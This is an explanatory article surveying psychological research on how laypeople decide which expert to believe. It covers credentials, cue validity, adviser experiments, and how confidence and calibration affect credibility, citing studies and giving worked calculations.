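# How laypeople choose which expert to believe: the psychological evidence

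## How do psychologists study whom people believe?

People regularly rely on claims about drugs, pensions, bridges or the climate that they lack the knowledge to check. They are laypeople with respect to those claims, even if they are experts in something else, as a cardiologist is a layperson about bridges. Laypeople look instead for signs that the source can be trusted, such as a professional title, a steady voice or the agreement of other experts, which psychologists call cues. Since the mid-twentieth century, psychologists have studied which cues people use and whether sources with those cues are more likely to be right.

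During the COVID-19 pandemic, some scientists openly disagreed with statements by the World Health Organization (WHO) about how well face masks protect against the disease, as Hendriks, Mayweg-Paus and colleagues (2020) recount in *Constraints and Affordances of Online Engagement With Scientific Information*. A viewer could have heard a WHO official and one of these scientists contradict each other on the same evening's news. Most viewers lacked the knowledge of virology, epidemiology, biology and chemistry needed to understand how the virus spreads, but they still had to decide whether to wear a mask.

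Laypeople who cannot settle what is true usually ask whom to believe instead, as Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) describe in *Measuring Laypeople’s Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*. This question is easier but still hard. People outside a field cannot directly evaluate what its experts tell them. Philosophers call this the novice–expert problem, a term that *Believing to belong* takes from Alvin Goldman's 2001 work. *Informed trust in science* treats trust as the basic way citizens engage with science, since the division of labour leaves them dependent on experts. This is probably slightly overstated, because a layperson can still notice when a speaker contradicts himself or gives no evidence for a claim. But such checks are of little help when both sides are coherent and cite studies.

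Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people constantly check what others tell them for error and deceit, mostly without noticing. They call this checking epistemic vigilance and compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but still track where others are heading and become more alert when someone behaves oddly. Vigilance is thus the opposite of blind trust, but it supports ordinary trust. People can apply it to the content of a message or to its source. A reliable source has to be competent, meaning she has real information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it. Both depend on the topic and the occasion. For example, someone may trust a friend on Japanese prints, but less when she is selling one. Judging each case separately takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression of the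 person.

Not all psychologists accept that vigilance is always active. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues in the early 1990s, participants read supposed definitions of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal marking it as true or false. When the experimenters distracted them during the signal, participants tended to remember false definitions as true, which suggested that people accept a statement first and reject it only with further effort. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what the words meant. They point to later experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, who used statements whose falsity would matter to a listener and did not find automatic acceptance. This is good evidence against the idea that people believe everything by default, but it doesn't show whether they are vigilant about the right things.

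### Cue validity and cue use

Much of the research on trust in experts depends on separating two parts of that last question. Cue validity is how well a cue tracks the source's accuracy or knowledge, and cue use is how strongly the cue influences the listener. The distinction comes from the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) presents the model as a symmetrical diagram. The thing a person wants to know but cannot observe is on the left, the person's judgment of it is on the right, and the observable cues are between them, like a lens. Lines connect each cue to the truth, representing cue validity (Brunswik's own tradition calls it "ecological validity"), and to the judgment, representing cue use. An arc joins the truth to the judgment, and its strength, usually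 a correlation, measures how accurate the person is.

Kenneth Hammond applied the model to professional judgment in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists each estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared their estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation between estimate and score was 0.47. Hammond could also calculate how closely each feature correlated with the patients' IQ scores and with each clinician's estimates. Studies of trust in experts can follow the same plan, with the speaker's accuracy in place of the IQ score, the speaker's manner and credentials in place of the Rorschach features, and the listener's trust in place of the clinician's estimate.

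The cues people use to judge whom to believe may not be the ones that indicate accuracy. Kaminski and Sporer (2018), in *Observer judgments of identification accuracy are affected by non‐valid cues*, collected 48 statements in which eyewitnesses identified someone, half of them correctly. Observers who judged the statements relied heavily on how confident the witness seemed, although that impression was not a valid sign of a correct identification. People can keep such a habit for years because they seldom learn which witness or adviser was right. A cue's validity depends on the setting, however, so confidence may be informative elsewhere, and a different set of witnesses might have given another result.

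Valid cues can also lose their value when unreliable sources copy them. References to research are a reasonable sign that a writer has evidence, but anyone can add them. In four experiments with almost 2,000 American participants, O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin (2021) presented false claims, including a story about a fictional virus made as a bioweapon. Participants who trusted science were more likely to believe and pass on the claims when they contained scientific references. When nobody uses a valid cue, it is often because the cue is hard to find. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme note that a website may give its author's field and employer only in the site notice, where readers have to look for them.

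A small calculation shows how validity can collapse without any change in the listener. Suppose that half of all speakers are experts, that experts sound confident 80% of the time, and that non-experts sound confident 40% of the time. Among 100 speakers, 40 experts and 20 non-experts will then sound confident. The probability that a confident speaker is an expert is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67.

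Before hearing anyone speak, the listener could only have put the probability that a given speaker is an expert at 0.5, so confidence is informative. Suppose the non-experts then take a course in public speaking and learn to sound confident 80% of the time, as often as the experts do. Of the 100 speakers, 40 experts and 40 non-experts now sound confident, and the probability that a confident speaker is an expert falls to 0.5. Confidence no longer helps the listener identify experts, but the listener still trusts confident speakers as much as before.

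The effect is larger when two speakers disagree and only one is an expert, assuming that neither speaker's confidence depends on the other's. Before the course, only the expert sounds confident in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of such pairs, and only the non-expert does in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. A listener who believes the only confident speaker is therefore right in 48 out of 56 cases, or 86% of the time. After the course, both figures are 16%, so the same rule is right only half the time.

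### Ratings of credibility

The oldest way to measure cue use is to ask people how trustworthy they find a source, then test whether the source's name changes what they believe. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, did both with history students at Yale. In what looked like a general opinion survey, the students gave their views on several topics and rated the trustworthiness of a long list of sources on a five-point scale. Five days later the senior experimenter, presented as a guest lecturer, handed out booklets of short articles. Every student read about the same four topics, but the source named at the end of each article varied. An article on whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine named the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its source in some booklets and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* in others. Almost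 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with about 1% for *Pravda*.

Across the four topics, the net share of cases in which students moved towards the article's position was 23.0% for the trusted sources and 6.6% for the distrusted ones. Students learned the facts about equally well from both, answering 84.0% and 81.5% of quiz questions correctly, so the source's name affected their opinions but had little effect on their learning. The effect on opinions varied by topic: on atomic submarines the figures were 36% for the trusted source and zero for the distrusted one, while on the future of cinemas the distrusted source was slightly more persuasive. The main analysis covered only 61 students, and without an unnamed source for comparison it could not separate the effect of a trusted name from that of a distrusted one.

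The same students' ratings of a source did not always match its influence on them. Four weeks later, agreement with the trusted sources had dropped and agreement with the distrusted ones had grown, leaving net changes of about 12% and 14% respectively. The trusted sources had lost their advantage, yet Hovland and Weiss found no significant change in how trustworthy the students considered them. They suggested that readers gradually stop connecting what they read with who wrote it. In *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, Gillig and Greenwald (1974) ran seven replications with 656 participants and did not find that distrusted sources gained influence over time. They did find that trusted sources lost influence over time when participants were unprepared to argue back.

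Ratings are easy to collect and can separate different kinds of trust; later scales distinguish competence from honesty and goodwill. But raters have nothing at stake and don't have to act on their answers. Someone may also respect a scientist but doubt a particular claim, so *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* measured trust in the scientist and belief in the claim separately.

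### Adviser experiments

Adviser experiments measure what people do with the information they receive. In the standard design, the judge–adviser system, a participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise. The tasks are often mundane: in *Cognitive and Emotional Factors Influencing the Incorporation of Advice Into Decision Making*, participants estimated the number of coins in 12 jars. Researchers usually express the result as the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the participant covers:

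weight of advice = |final − first| / |advice − first|

Suppose a participant first guesses 150 coins, the adviser says 180, and the participant settles on 171. The weight of advice is 21 / 30 = 0.7. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. If two people's guesses are independent and equally good, it makes sense to average them, which means moving 50% of the way, so people in these experiments usually give advice too little weight.

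The formula has some awkward properties, several of which Woo (2025) discusses in *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*. It gives no value when the first estimate equals the advice. It also ignores direction, so a participant who moves away from the advice, from 150 to 141, gets the same 0.3 as one who moves toward it, from 150 to 159. Moves away from the advice are uncommon, and researchers often discard or cap them. The formula also requires answers on a numerical scale. For questions with two options, Woo takes the average change in a participant's confidence after the adviser agrees and subtracts the average change after the adviser disagrees. If confidence rises by 8 points after agreement and falls by 12 after disagreement, the adviser's influence is 20.

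How much a movement towards advice reveals about trust is debatable. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* treats it as a behavioural measure of trust, and a finer one than a yes-or-no question. But *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* reports that the movement also depends on how sure people are of their own first answer. If two participants think equally well of an adviser, the one who is less sure of her own guess will move further. The measure is therefore safest for comparing advisers when the participants and tasks are similar. A high weight on advice also doesn't prove over-trust, which means relying on a source more than its accuracy warrants. If the jar in the example holds 175 coins, moving to 171 cuts the error from 25 to 4, but if it holds 160, the error grows from 10 to 11. To identify over-trust, researchers need to know how accurate the adviser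 is over many trials, and a great strength of these experiments is that researchers can set that accuracy themselves.

### Conjoint experiments, surveys and measures of accuracy

Real experts come with many cues at once, so conjoint experiments vary them together. A respondent might read two short profiles of scientists that list a degree, a source of funding and a political party, and choose which scientist to believe. A computer sets each attribute at random. Over thousands of choices, the other attributes average out, so researchers can compare how often respondents pick scientists with and without a doctorate. The method puts very different cues on a common scale. However, it gives respondents facts that they might never have noticed in life, and because the scientists are imaginary, it measures cue use but not cue validity. Ordinary surveys can show how common an attitude is in a whole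 population, which a laboratory study of a few hundred volunteers cannot. Surveys are weak evidence about causes, because if people who trust scientists also follow medical advice more often, education or politics may explain both.

Judging validity also requires measuring the source's accuracy. Calibration is how closely a source's confidence matches how often it is right, so a well-calibrated adviser is right on about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence. Discrimination is the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Its common measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cohen's d and eta squared describe how much a cue influences people. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread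 of individual scores). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Eta squared is the share of the total variation in an outcome that is associated with one factor, so a value of 0.06 means 6%.

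## Do laypeople notice credentials, experience and other good signs of expertise?

Laypeople do notice signs of expertise, at least when researchers display them clearly. In surveys, people say they look for experience and relevant qualifications, and in experiments both raise trust much more than a famous university or a large following does. It is less clear whether people would find these signs themselves, or recognise good research without being told it is good.

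### What people say they use

Johnson (2022), in *An Audience-Centered Analysis of Cues to Which Group of Disputing Scientists*, surveyed 534 Americans in October 2015 about how they would decide which of two disagreeing groups of scientists was right. Each respondent read about one real dispute: what dark matter consists of, how far people should cut down on salt, or how beneficial or risky nanotechnology is. They then answered five questions, on 5-point scales, about each of 22 cues, such as the scientists' degrees, awards, employers and nationality, the share of studies on their side and their use of control groups. The questions included how reliably the cue shows that one group is more competent, how often respondents' own information sources mention it and how often they had used it.

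When respondents picked the best cues, they most often chose how long the scientists had worked on the topic and whether they had advanced degrees in a closely related field. Several signs of research quality also ranked high, such as control groups, up-to-date evidence and results that independent scientists had replicated. Respondents gave little weight to whether the scientists could profit from their position, whether they were American, and whether the respondent would benefit if the scientists were right. Similarity to the respondent in gender, ethnicity or age also ranked low, especially among people interested in scientific disputes. On average, they rated it 2.30 out of 5 as a sign of which group of scientists was more competent, while people with little interest rated it 3.05.

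Respondents generally said they made more use of the cues they rated as more reliable, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 would mean identical orders). This is weak evidence about behaviour, because the same people gave both answers within minutes and may have wanted to appear sensible. Only 48.5% of the sample said they had heard of a dispute between groups of scientists and tried to decide who was right, so many of the others were probably describing a task they had never attempted. The questions were also demanding, and about three quarters of respondents gave at least one cue the same score on all five scales. Johnson's main results come from the 346 who did so for no more than five cues. The sample was better educated than the American public, which may have favoured the research-quality cues.

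In *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise*, Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026) asked about individual experts instead of groups. In their first study, 208 American adults, split about equally among liberals, moderates and conservatives, rated how relevant 18 attributes would be to working out who is an expert. Each participant did this for three of six topics: skincare, nutrition, stock investments, abortion, homelessness and police brutality. Participants gave the highest ratings to personal experience, intelligence, moral character, financial incentives and reputation among the public. Years of education, a relevant degree and recognition from peers came next.

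The two surveys gave different results on money. Financial incentives were near the top of one list, while the scientists' interests were near the bottom of the other, even though people in Johnson's focus groups had stressed the need to "follow the money". Johnson suggests that respondents may have assumed both sides of a dispute had something to gain, so the cue could not help them choose. The wording may also have mattered, because Johnson asked which cues show competence, and a paid scientist can be competent and still slant the results.

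Some attributes mattered for only one topic. Participants in the study by Güngör and colleagues cared about an expert's wealth when the subject was stock investments, gender when it was abortion, and looks when it was skincare. These differences were large. For wealth, the topic explained about 40% of the variation in ratings that the other factors in the analysis did not.

### What raises trust

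To test whether these answers matched people's reactions, Güngör and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment in December 2024 with 498 participants recruited to resemble the American population. Each participant read six short biographies of fictional experts, one for each topic. The biographies varied the expert's gender and six signs of expertise, each in a stronger or weaker version, giving 128 possible combinations. Participants then rated their agreement with four statements, such as "I would trust this person's opinion on" the topic, and the researchers averaged the ratings into one trust score.

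The table shows how much the stronger version of each sign raised trust across the six topics, in standard deviations (SD).

| Sign | Stronger version | Weaker version | Rise in trust (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research experience | Long study of the topic | Short study of the topic | 0.54 |
| Degree | Relevant subject | Irrelevant subject | 0.53 |
| Peer recognition | Many citations and awards | None | 0.41 |
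| Anecdotal experience | Some personal experience | None | 0.16 |
| University | Ivy League | Less famous, such as Mayville State University | 0.11 |
| Public recognition | Many social media followers | None | 0.09 |

If trust scores follow a bell curve, a typical expert with long experience would score higher than about 71% of otherwise similar experts with short experience. A typical expert with many followers would score higher than only about 54% of those without many. If the effects add up, the last three signs together would raise trust by 0.36 SD, not enough to make up for an irrelevant degree. Participants therefore gave most weight to the signs that most people would expect to indicate knowledge.

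There were exceptions. Being a self-made multimillionaire raised participants' trust in an expert on stocks as much as having a degree in finance instead of classics. Investors can get rich by luck, so wealth is probably a worse sign of knowledge than participants took it to be. Participants also trusted a woman more than a man on abortion, and assumed she had more personal experience of it.

Güngör and colleagues stress how much the two studies overlap, and the results do match for degrees and peer recognition. They match much less well for personal experience, which people had rated among the most relevant attributes but which raised trust by only 0.16 SD. People had also rated public reputation highly, yet a large following hardly affected trust. People may be wrong about what influences them. But the biographies may also have offered weaker versions of what the earlier participants had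 in mind, since an anecdote is less than years of living with an illness, and having many followers isn't the same as having a good reputation. The experiment also left out intelligence and moral character, two of the attributes people had rated highest, so it cannot show whether those ratings were accurate.

These effects come from biographies that did not mention the expert's opinions. In a third study by the same researchers, whether the expert shared the participant's view on abortion affected trust more than the expert's qualifications did. Credentials may still decide whom people believe in many everyday cases, because most scientific claims people come across are not politically charged. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* gives this as a reason for choosing non-partisan topics.

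### How one good sign improves the others

Participants in the conjoint experiment also gave their impressions of each attribute separately, for example how long the expert had studied the topic and how prestigious the university was. A computer had set the attributes independently, so whether an expert had a relevant degree was unrelated to the other facts in the biography. Yet participants thought that experts with a relevant degree had also studied the topic for longer, had attended a more prestigious university and were better known to the public. Güngör and colleagues call this spillover and compare it to the halo effect, in which one good impression of a person improves judgments of that person's unrelated qualities.

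Some spillover is reasonable. Scientists with many awards often become known to the public, and someone with a degree in nutrition has spent several years studying it. A higher opinion of the university when the biography names it is harder to justify, although participants who had never heard of the university might have been guessing. Spillover can also lead people to count the same fact twice. Suppose a biography says that an expert has a relevant degree but has worked on the topic for only a short time. A reader who lets the degree raise her estimate of the expert's experience, and then trusts the expert for both, gives the degree too much weight. Spillover would also make a false credential more useful to the person claiming it, because the credential would improve readers' impressions of the rest of the biography.

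### Choosing between groups of scientists

Experiments on scientific disputes broadly support Johnson's survey. In two of them, described in *Experiments in Lay Cues to the Relative Validity of Positions Taken*, Johnson (2019) gave members of US online panels information that favoured one side of a real dispute about dark matter, marijuana or sea-level rise. People were more likely to choose the side the cues favoured. The strongest cues were the quality of the information, the majority position among scientists, experience and the university that had awarded the scientists' degrees. The weakest were the scientists' interests and their similarity to the participant in demographics or values. For eight cues tested in experiments, Johnson later found a rank correlation of 0.71 between their effects on people's choices and their survey rankings. With only eight cues, a few changes in rank would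 alter that figure noticeably, but it suggests that people have some insight into what persuades them.

Johnson, Mayorga and Dieckmann (2023), in *How people decide who is correct when groups of scientists disagree*, used the same three disputes with a much larger sample of 3,150 Americans. They tested seven cues: replication, information quality, the majority position, where the scientists earned their degrees, experience, employer and the support of groups that the participant trusts. Participants saw three cues at a time. If each participant saw one set of three and all sets were equally common, about 1,350 people, or three-sevenths of the sample, would have seen any given cue.

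The majority position, replication, information quality and experience had the most influence. The source of the degree was no longer among the strongest cues, which fits the small effect of an Ivy League degree in the biographies. The importance of the majority position is less settled than these results suggest, because Johnson found in a 2018 experiment that the proportion of scientists on each side had little effect on people's views of the topic.

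The cues affected judgments about dark matter most and judgments about marijuana least. This may be because few people have a prior opinion about dark matter and many have one about marijuana, but the evidence is mixed. In the 2019 experiments, cues tended to have less effect when the topic was familiar or participants felt they knew about it. In the larger study, however, neither engagement with the topic nor prior attitudes had even a small effect on how people responded to the cues. The three disputes also differ in many other ways, including how much the answer matters to daily life, so familiarity may not be the reason. General mistrust of scientists did moderately weaken the effects of the top cues.

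People also care about how individual scientists work. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, surveyed 4,786 American adults, along with smaller groups of undergraduates and researchers. Respondents judged scientists more by how they pursued knowledge and responded to attempts to replicate their work than by whether the original result was true. They also preferred a scientist with boring but certain results to one with exciting but uncertain results.

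### Matching the expert to the question

The effect of a relevant degree shows that people consider what someone is an expert in, rather than treating expertise as one general quality. But the experiment tested only wide gaps between fields, and narrower ones may be harder to judge. Güngör and colleagues mention Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who promoted very large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert in one field passes judgment in another without the necessary competence. Laypeople might consider chemistry close enough to medicine for Pauling's Nobel Prize to make him credible on cancer treatment.

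Research by Frank Keil, Judith Danovitch and others, reviewed in *The Minds That Matter* (2025), indicates that children gradually learn, starting early, that different subjects call for different experts. A child who understands this might ask a doctor about a broken arm and a mechanic about a broken car, without assuming that either is cleverer overall. Children also show a halo effect. If they think well of someone's character, they tend to think well of that person's knowledge too.

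Children keep track of who has been right even before they can reason about professions. In the classic test, which Melissa Koenig, Paul Harris and their colleagues helped to establish, a child watches two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. The two then give different names for an object the child has never seen. Preschool children usually accept the name from the person who was right before, as *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* explains. This differs from judging credentials because the child already knows what a ball or a shoe is called and can check the speakers' accuracy directly, which an adult comparing two virologists usually cannot do.

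When two speakers seem equally knowledgeable, young children tend to prefer the one who resembles them. According to *Development of strategic social information seeking*, they favour people with a native accent or of their own gender, both when choosing whom to ask and when deciding whose answer to accept. *The Effects of Teacher Rewards and Their Types* (2025) distinguishes two processes that could produce children's choices. A child may form a general liking for someone and accept whatever that person says, or may work out what the person is able to know. The classic test cannot show which process a child used, because both would lead the child to the accurate speaker.

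### When a title or label is enough

A title alone can make people more likely to believe someone. *How the expertise heuristic accelerates decision-making and credibility judgments in social media* (Meinert and Krämer, 2022) reviews earlier studies in which readers found health-related tweets, articles about media violence and online reviews more credible when the author's name, role or profession suggested expertise. The effect was particularly strong among people who were not very interested in the topic. Many researchers explain this by the expertise heuristic, the mental shortcut of assuming that experts' statements can be trusted. A person who follows it strictly judges a statement only by whether its source is labelled an expert.

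Meinert and Krämer tested whether people rely on an expertise label alone. Their 185 participants made 48 choices between two sources of information, which could differ in whether the source was labelled an expert, how other users had rated it, whether the post included pictures and how long it was. Participants chose faster when the expertise label was present, which is consistent with using it as a shortcut, but the other attributes still affected their choices. In the 24 choices where only one source had the label, participants picked that source 45.7% of the time, and a majority picked it in 14 of the 24. This shows that the label was not decisive, at least in a task that set all the attributes side by side. It doesn't show that the label put people off, because the other source often had different advantages.

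A source's standing may count for more in ordinary reading. *Evidence-based scientific thinking and decision-making in everyday life* (2024) describes a task in which participants read six online articles of varying scientific quality to decide how to vote on a real petition about a scientific issue. A source's social authority was a powerful cue to its credibility, above the actual quality and relevance of the articles.

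This seems to conflict with the strong effects of replication and information quality in the experiments on scientific disputes. The results probably differ because participants in those experiments were told which side had the better evidence, whereas readers of the articles had to judge the quality themselves. People may value good research but fail to recognise it, and would then rely on the source's reputation. Journalists could help by reporting whether other scientists have replicated a finding, since readers can use that fact without being able to assess the study.

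### Fictional biographies and real encounters

The biographies in the conjoint experiment made expertise unusually easy to see. Güngör and colleagues say they chose large contrasts to get the largest effects, and that experts and non-experts may differ less starkly in real life. The effect of 0.53 SD for a relevant degree comes from comparing subjects as different as finance and classics. It would probably be smaller for two closely related branches of medicine, even if only one of them covered the patient's illness.

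Real credentials also tend to occur together. In the experiment, the computer set each attribute independently, so about half of the experts with long research experience had an irrelevant degree. In real life, most people who have studied a disease for twenty years trained in a related subject, so a reader who knows about the twenty years learns little more from the degree. Each sign may therefore make less difference in real life than it did in the experiment.

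As in other conjoint experiments, participants also received facts that they might have missed in real life, and they had little reason to suspect that any were false. Someone watching an interview may hear only a job title. Johnson's respondents ranked the type of degree among the cues their information sources mentioned most often, but they were relying on memory, and nobody checked the sources. A written biography also leaves out the expert's voice and face. In a real conversation, a layperson would notice how confidently and fluently the expert spoke, and these impressions could strengthen or overwhelm the effect of a credential.

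## When does sounding sure make an adviser more believable?

Laypeople tend to believe the more confident-sounding of two equally trained experts as long as they can't tell whether the advice is right. Once they learn that it was wrong, they usually trust an adviser who admitted doubt more than one who said she was certain. But an adviser who looked certain without saying so often keeps her advantage over a hesitant rival, even after the advice proves wrong.

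### Two explanations

Psychologists disagree about why confidence persuades. One view is that people follow a confidence heuristic, assuming that a more confident source is more accurate. If so, advisers always gain by sounding sure. The rival view, the calibration hypothesis, is that people believe advisers more when their confidence matches their accuracy, so sounding sure helps an adviser who turns out to be right and hurts one who turns out to be wrong. Both views predict that confidence helps when listeners never learn whether the adviser was right, so only experiments that reveal this can distinguish between them.

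Experiments with real advisers are a poor test of whether confidence persuades even when it carries no information. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that in many earlier studies the advisers' natural confidence was correlated with their accuracy. Participants who followed the more confident adviser may therefore have been using a valid cue. To rule this out, researchers have to invent advisers and set their confidence and accuracy separately.

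The type of question probably matters too. According to *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, confidence should have the most influence on matters of judgment, where people find it hard to put their reasons into words. If a problem has a demonstrable answer, someone who knows it can sometimes convince others by argument without sounding sure. But a layperson may be unable to follow a specialist's argument, which would give confidence more influence.

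### Overconfident stock forecasters

The best-known evidence for the confidence heuristic comes from *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004). In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was moderate and reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident. Both always predicted the same direction, but the overconfident adviser was 15 percentage points more certain, putting the chance of a rise at 80%, for example, when the moderate adviser put it at 65%. Students saw what happened to each of 24 stocks, and the two advisers were right about the same 18.

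Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. Two thirds said they would rather hire him, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*. Price and Stone's explanation is that his confidence made students think he knew more and, in the third experiment, that he had also predicted the right direction more often, although the advisers had tied. Students who held these beliefs more strongly were more likely to prefer him. Price and Stone also built a quantitative model in which people infer both knowledge and correct predictions from confidence, and it reproduced the basic pattern of preferences.

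There is another possible reason for the students' choice. Suppose that the moderate adviser is 75% sure of every prediction, the overconfident one is 90% sure, and both are right about 18 stocks out of 24. For each of those 18 stocks, the overconfident adviser's figure is closer to what happened. A student who compares the advisers stock by stock will therefore put him ahead by 18 to 6. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, instead averages the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it did not:

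moderate adviser: (18 × 0.25² + 6 × 0.75²) / 24 ≈ 0.19

overconfident adviser: (18 × 0.10² + 6 × 0.90²) / 24 = 0.21

A lower score is better, so the moderate adviser is the slightly better forecaster, even though the extreme adviser was closer on three stocks out of four. Sah and colleagues raise the possibility that students noticed the extreme adviser was usually closer but not how far off he was on the remaining six stocks. Price and Stone suggested that students may have liked the extreme judgments because they separated likely winners from losers more sharply.

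The harm from preferring the overconfident adviser depends on how a client uses the advice. A client who only wants to know whether to buy a stock would do equally well with either adviser, because they always agree on whether the price will rise or fall. A client who invests more when the adviser is more certain would risk too much money with the overconfident one.

### Witnesses caught in an error

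Sounding sure can make a courtroom witness less believable if the witness is caught in a mistake. Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues tested this in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), and Jarrett describes their two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007). In one, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted being uncertain. In half of the versions, the witness also made an error, saying that the thief left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

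Students found a confident witness more credible than an uncertain one, unless they read that the witness had made an error. In that case, they found the uncertain witness more credible. An uncertain prosecution witness who had made an error was as likely to lead to a guilty verdict as a confident one who had made none. That comparison is rough, since each version probably had only about 12 readers.

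In the other experiment, 103 participants judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first, participants found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. Participants seem to have used these unrelated mistakes to judge how far to trust each witness's confidence, and then applied that judgment to the accounts of the accident.

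In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)*, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) had participants choose between opposing witnesses to a car accident. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choices. Participants believed well-calibrated witnesses, whose confidence had matched their accuracy. The researchers interpret this to mean that participants cared whether a witness was justified in believing what she said.

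If people judge confidence by the evidence behind it, they should forgive a confident error when the speaker had good evidence. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) tested this in *Speaker trustworthiness*. They give the example of a witness who confidently identifies the wrong passenger in a car because the passenger has an identical twin. Participants restored their trust in a confident speaker who was wrong but had strong evidence. They also lost trust in a confident speaker who was right but had weak evidence, like a witness who names the right passenger without having seen the passenger's face. A scientist whose confident advice is later overturned may therefore keep the public's trust, but only if people learn how good her evidence was at the time.

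These judgments require people to compare a speaker's confidence with her accuracy, and young children do not seem to do this. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged 5 and 6 considered both an informant's confidence and her accuracy, but only adults trusted poorly calibrated informants less. The witness studies made the comparison easy for adults, because participants read about the mistake instead of having to find it. A patient or an investor may never find out that an adviser was wrong, or may have to pay to find out.

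### What changes when people see the results

Sah and colleagues designed two studies to explain why overconfidence had helped the stock forecasters but not the witnesses. Participants estimated people's weight from head-and-shoulders photographs. All the weights were between 90 and 230 pounds, and participants divided 100% of their confidence among 14 ten-pound bands. They then saw which band an adviser had chosen and how confident the adviser said they were, and could revise their estimates. The researchers said that the adviser had seen a picture of the person's whole body, so participants had a good reason to listen. More accurate estimates earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

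This task has an advantage over predicting whether a stock will rise. With only two possible outcomes, an unsure adviser has to give a probability near 50%, which can never look very accurate. With 14 bands, an adviser can name the right one and still say she is only 30% sure.

In Study 1, 184 participants, mostly students, each received advice from one of four fictional advisers. The confident advisers were 95% sure on average and the unconfident ones 30% sure. For the first five photographs, the accurate advisers always named the correct weight band and the inaccurate ones missed it by two to four bands. Participants learned the true weight after each photograph. They then judged five more photographs without feedback, using advice that was always correct but didn't state the adviser's confidence. Afterward they rated the adviser's competence, reliability and similar qualities, which the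 researchers averaged into a credibility score.

Confidence helped accurate advisers and hurt inaccurate ones, as the calibration hypothesis predicts. Accurate advisers scored 4.00 if they were confident and 3.67 if they were not, while inaccurate advisers scored 2.23 if they were confident and 2.84 if they were not. Being wrong therefore lowered a confident adviser's score by 1.77 points, but an unconfident adviser's by only 0.83.

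Accuracy still mattered more than calibration. The accurate adviser who claimed to be only 30% sure was badly calibrated, since someone with a 30% chance of being right each time would name five correct bands in a row only about once in 400 attempts. The unconfident adviser who was always wrong was much better calibrated, since the same 30% chance would produce five misses in a row about 17% of the time. Yet participants scored the accurate adviser 0.83 points higher. They apparently disliked unjustified certainty much more than unjustified doubt.

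Accurate advisers had more actual influence than inaccurate ones, with an average weight of advice of 0.84 compared with 0.54, but confidence made no reliable difference. In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, Stanciu and Fiser (2022) point out that the advisers were either always right or always wrong, so participants who had noticed this had nothing to gain from attending to confidence. The result may therefore not generalise to advisers with mixed records, which most real advisers have. Stanciu and Fiser also mention a more worrying explanation, that people may criticise an overconfident adviser without discounting her next piece of advice.

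### When people cannot check, or have to pay

Study 2 varied how easily participants could learn whether the adviser was right. It had 377 participants, again mostly students, and used only five photographs. One group of 120 received this feedback for free, and another 131 received none. The other 126 could buy it before each photograph for one lottery ticket, and could win at most two tickets per photograph.

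The table shows the average weight of advice in each group, combining accurate and inaccurate advisers.

| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

With free feedback, the difference between confident and unconfident advisers was small enough to be due to chance. Without feedback, participants moved almost all the way to a confident adviser's estimate. They gave inaccurate advisers about as much weight as accurate ones (0.79 and 0.77) and rated them about equally accurate. Confident advisers received higher credibility scores than unconfident ones (3.54 compared with 3.20).

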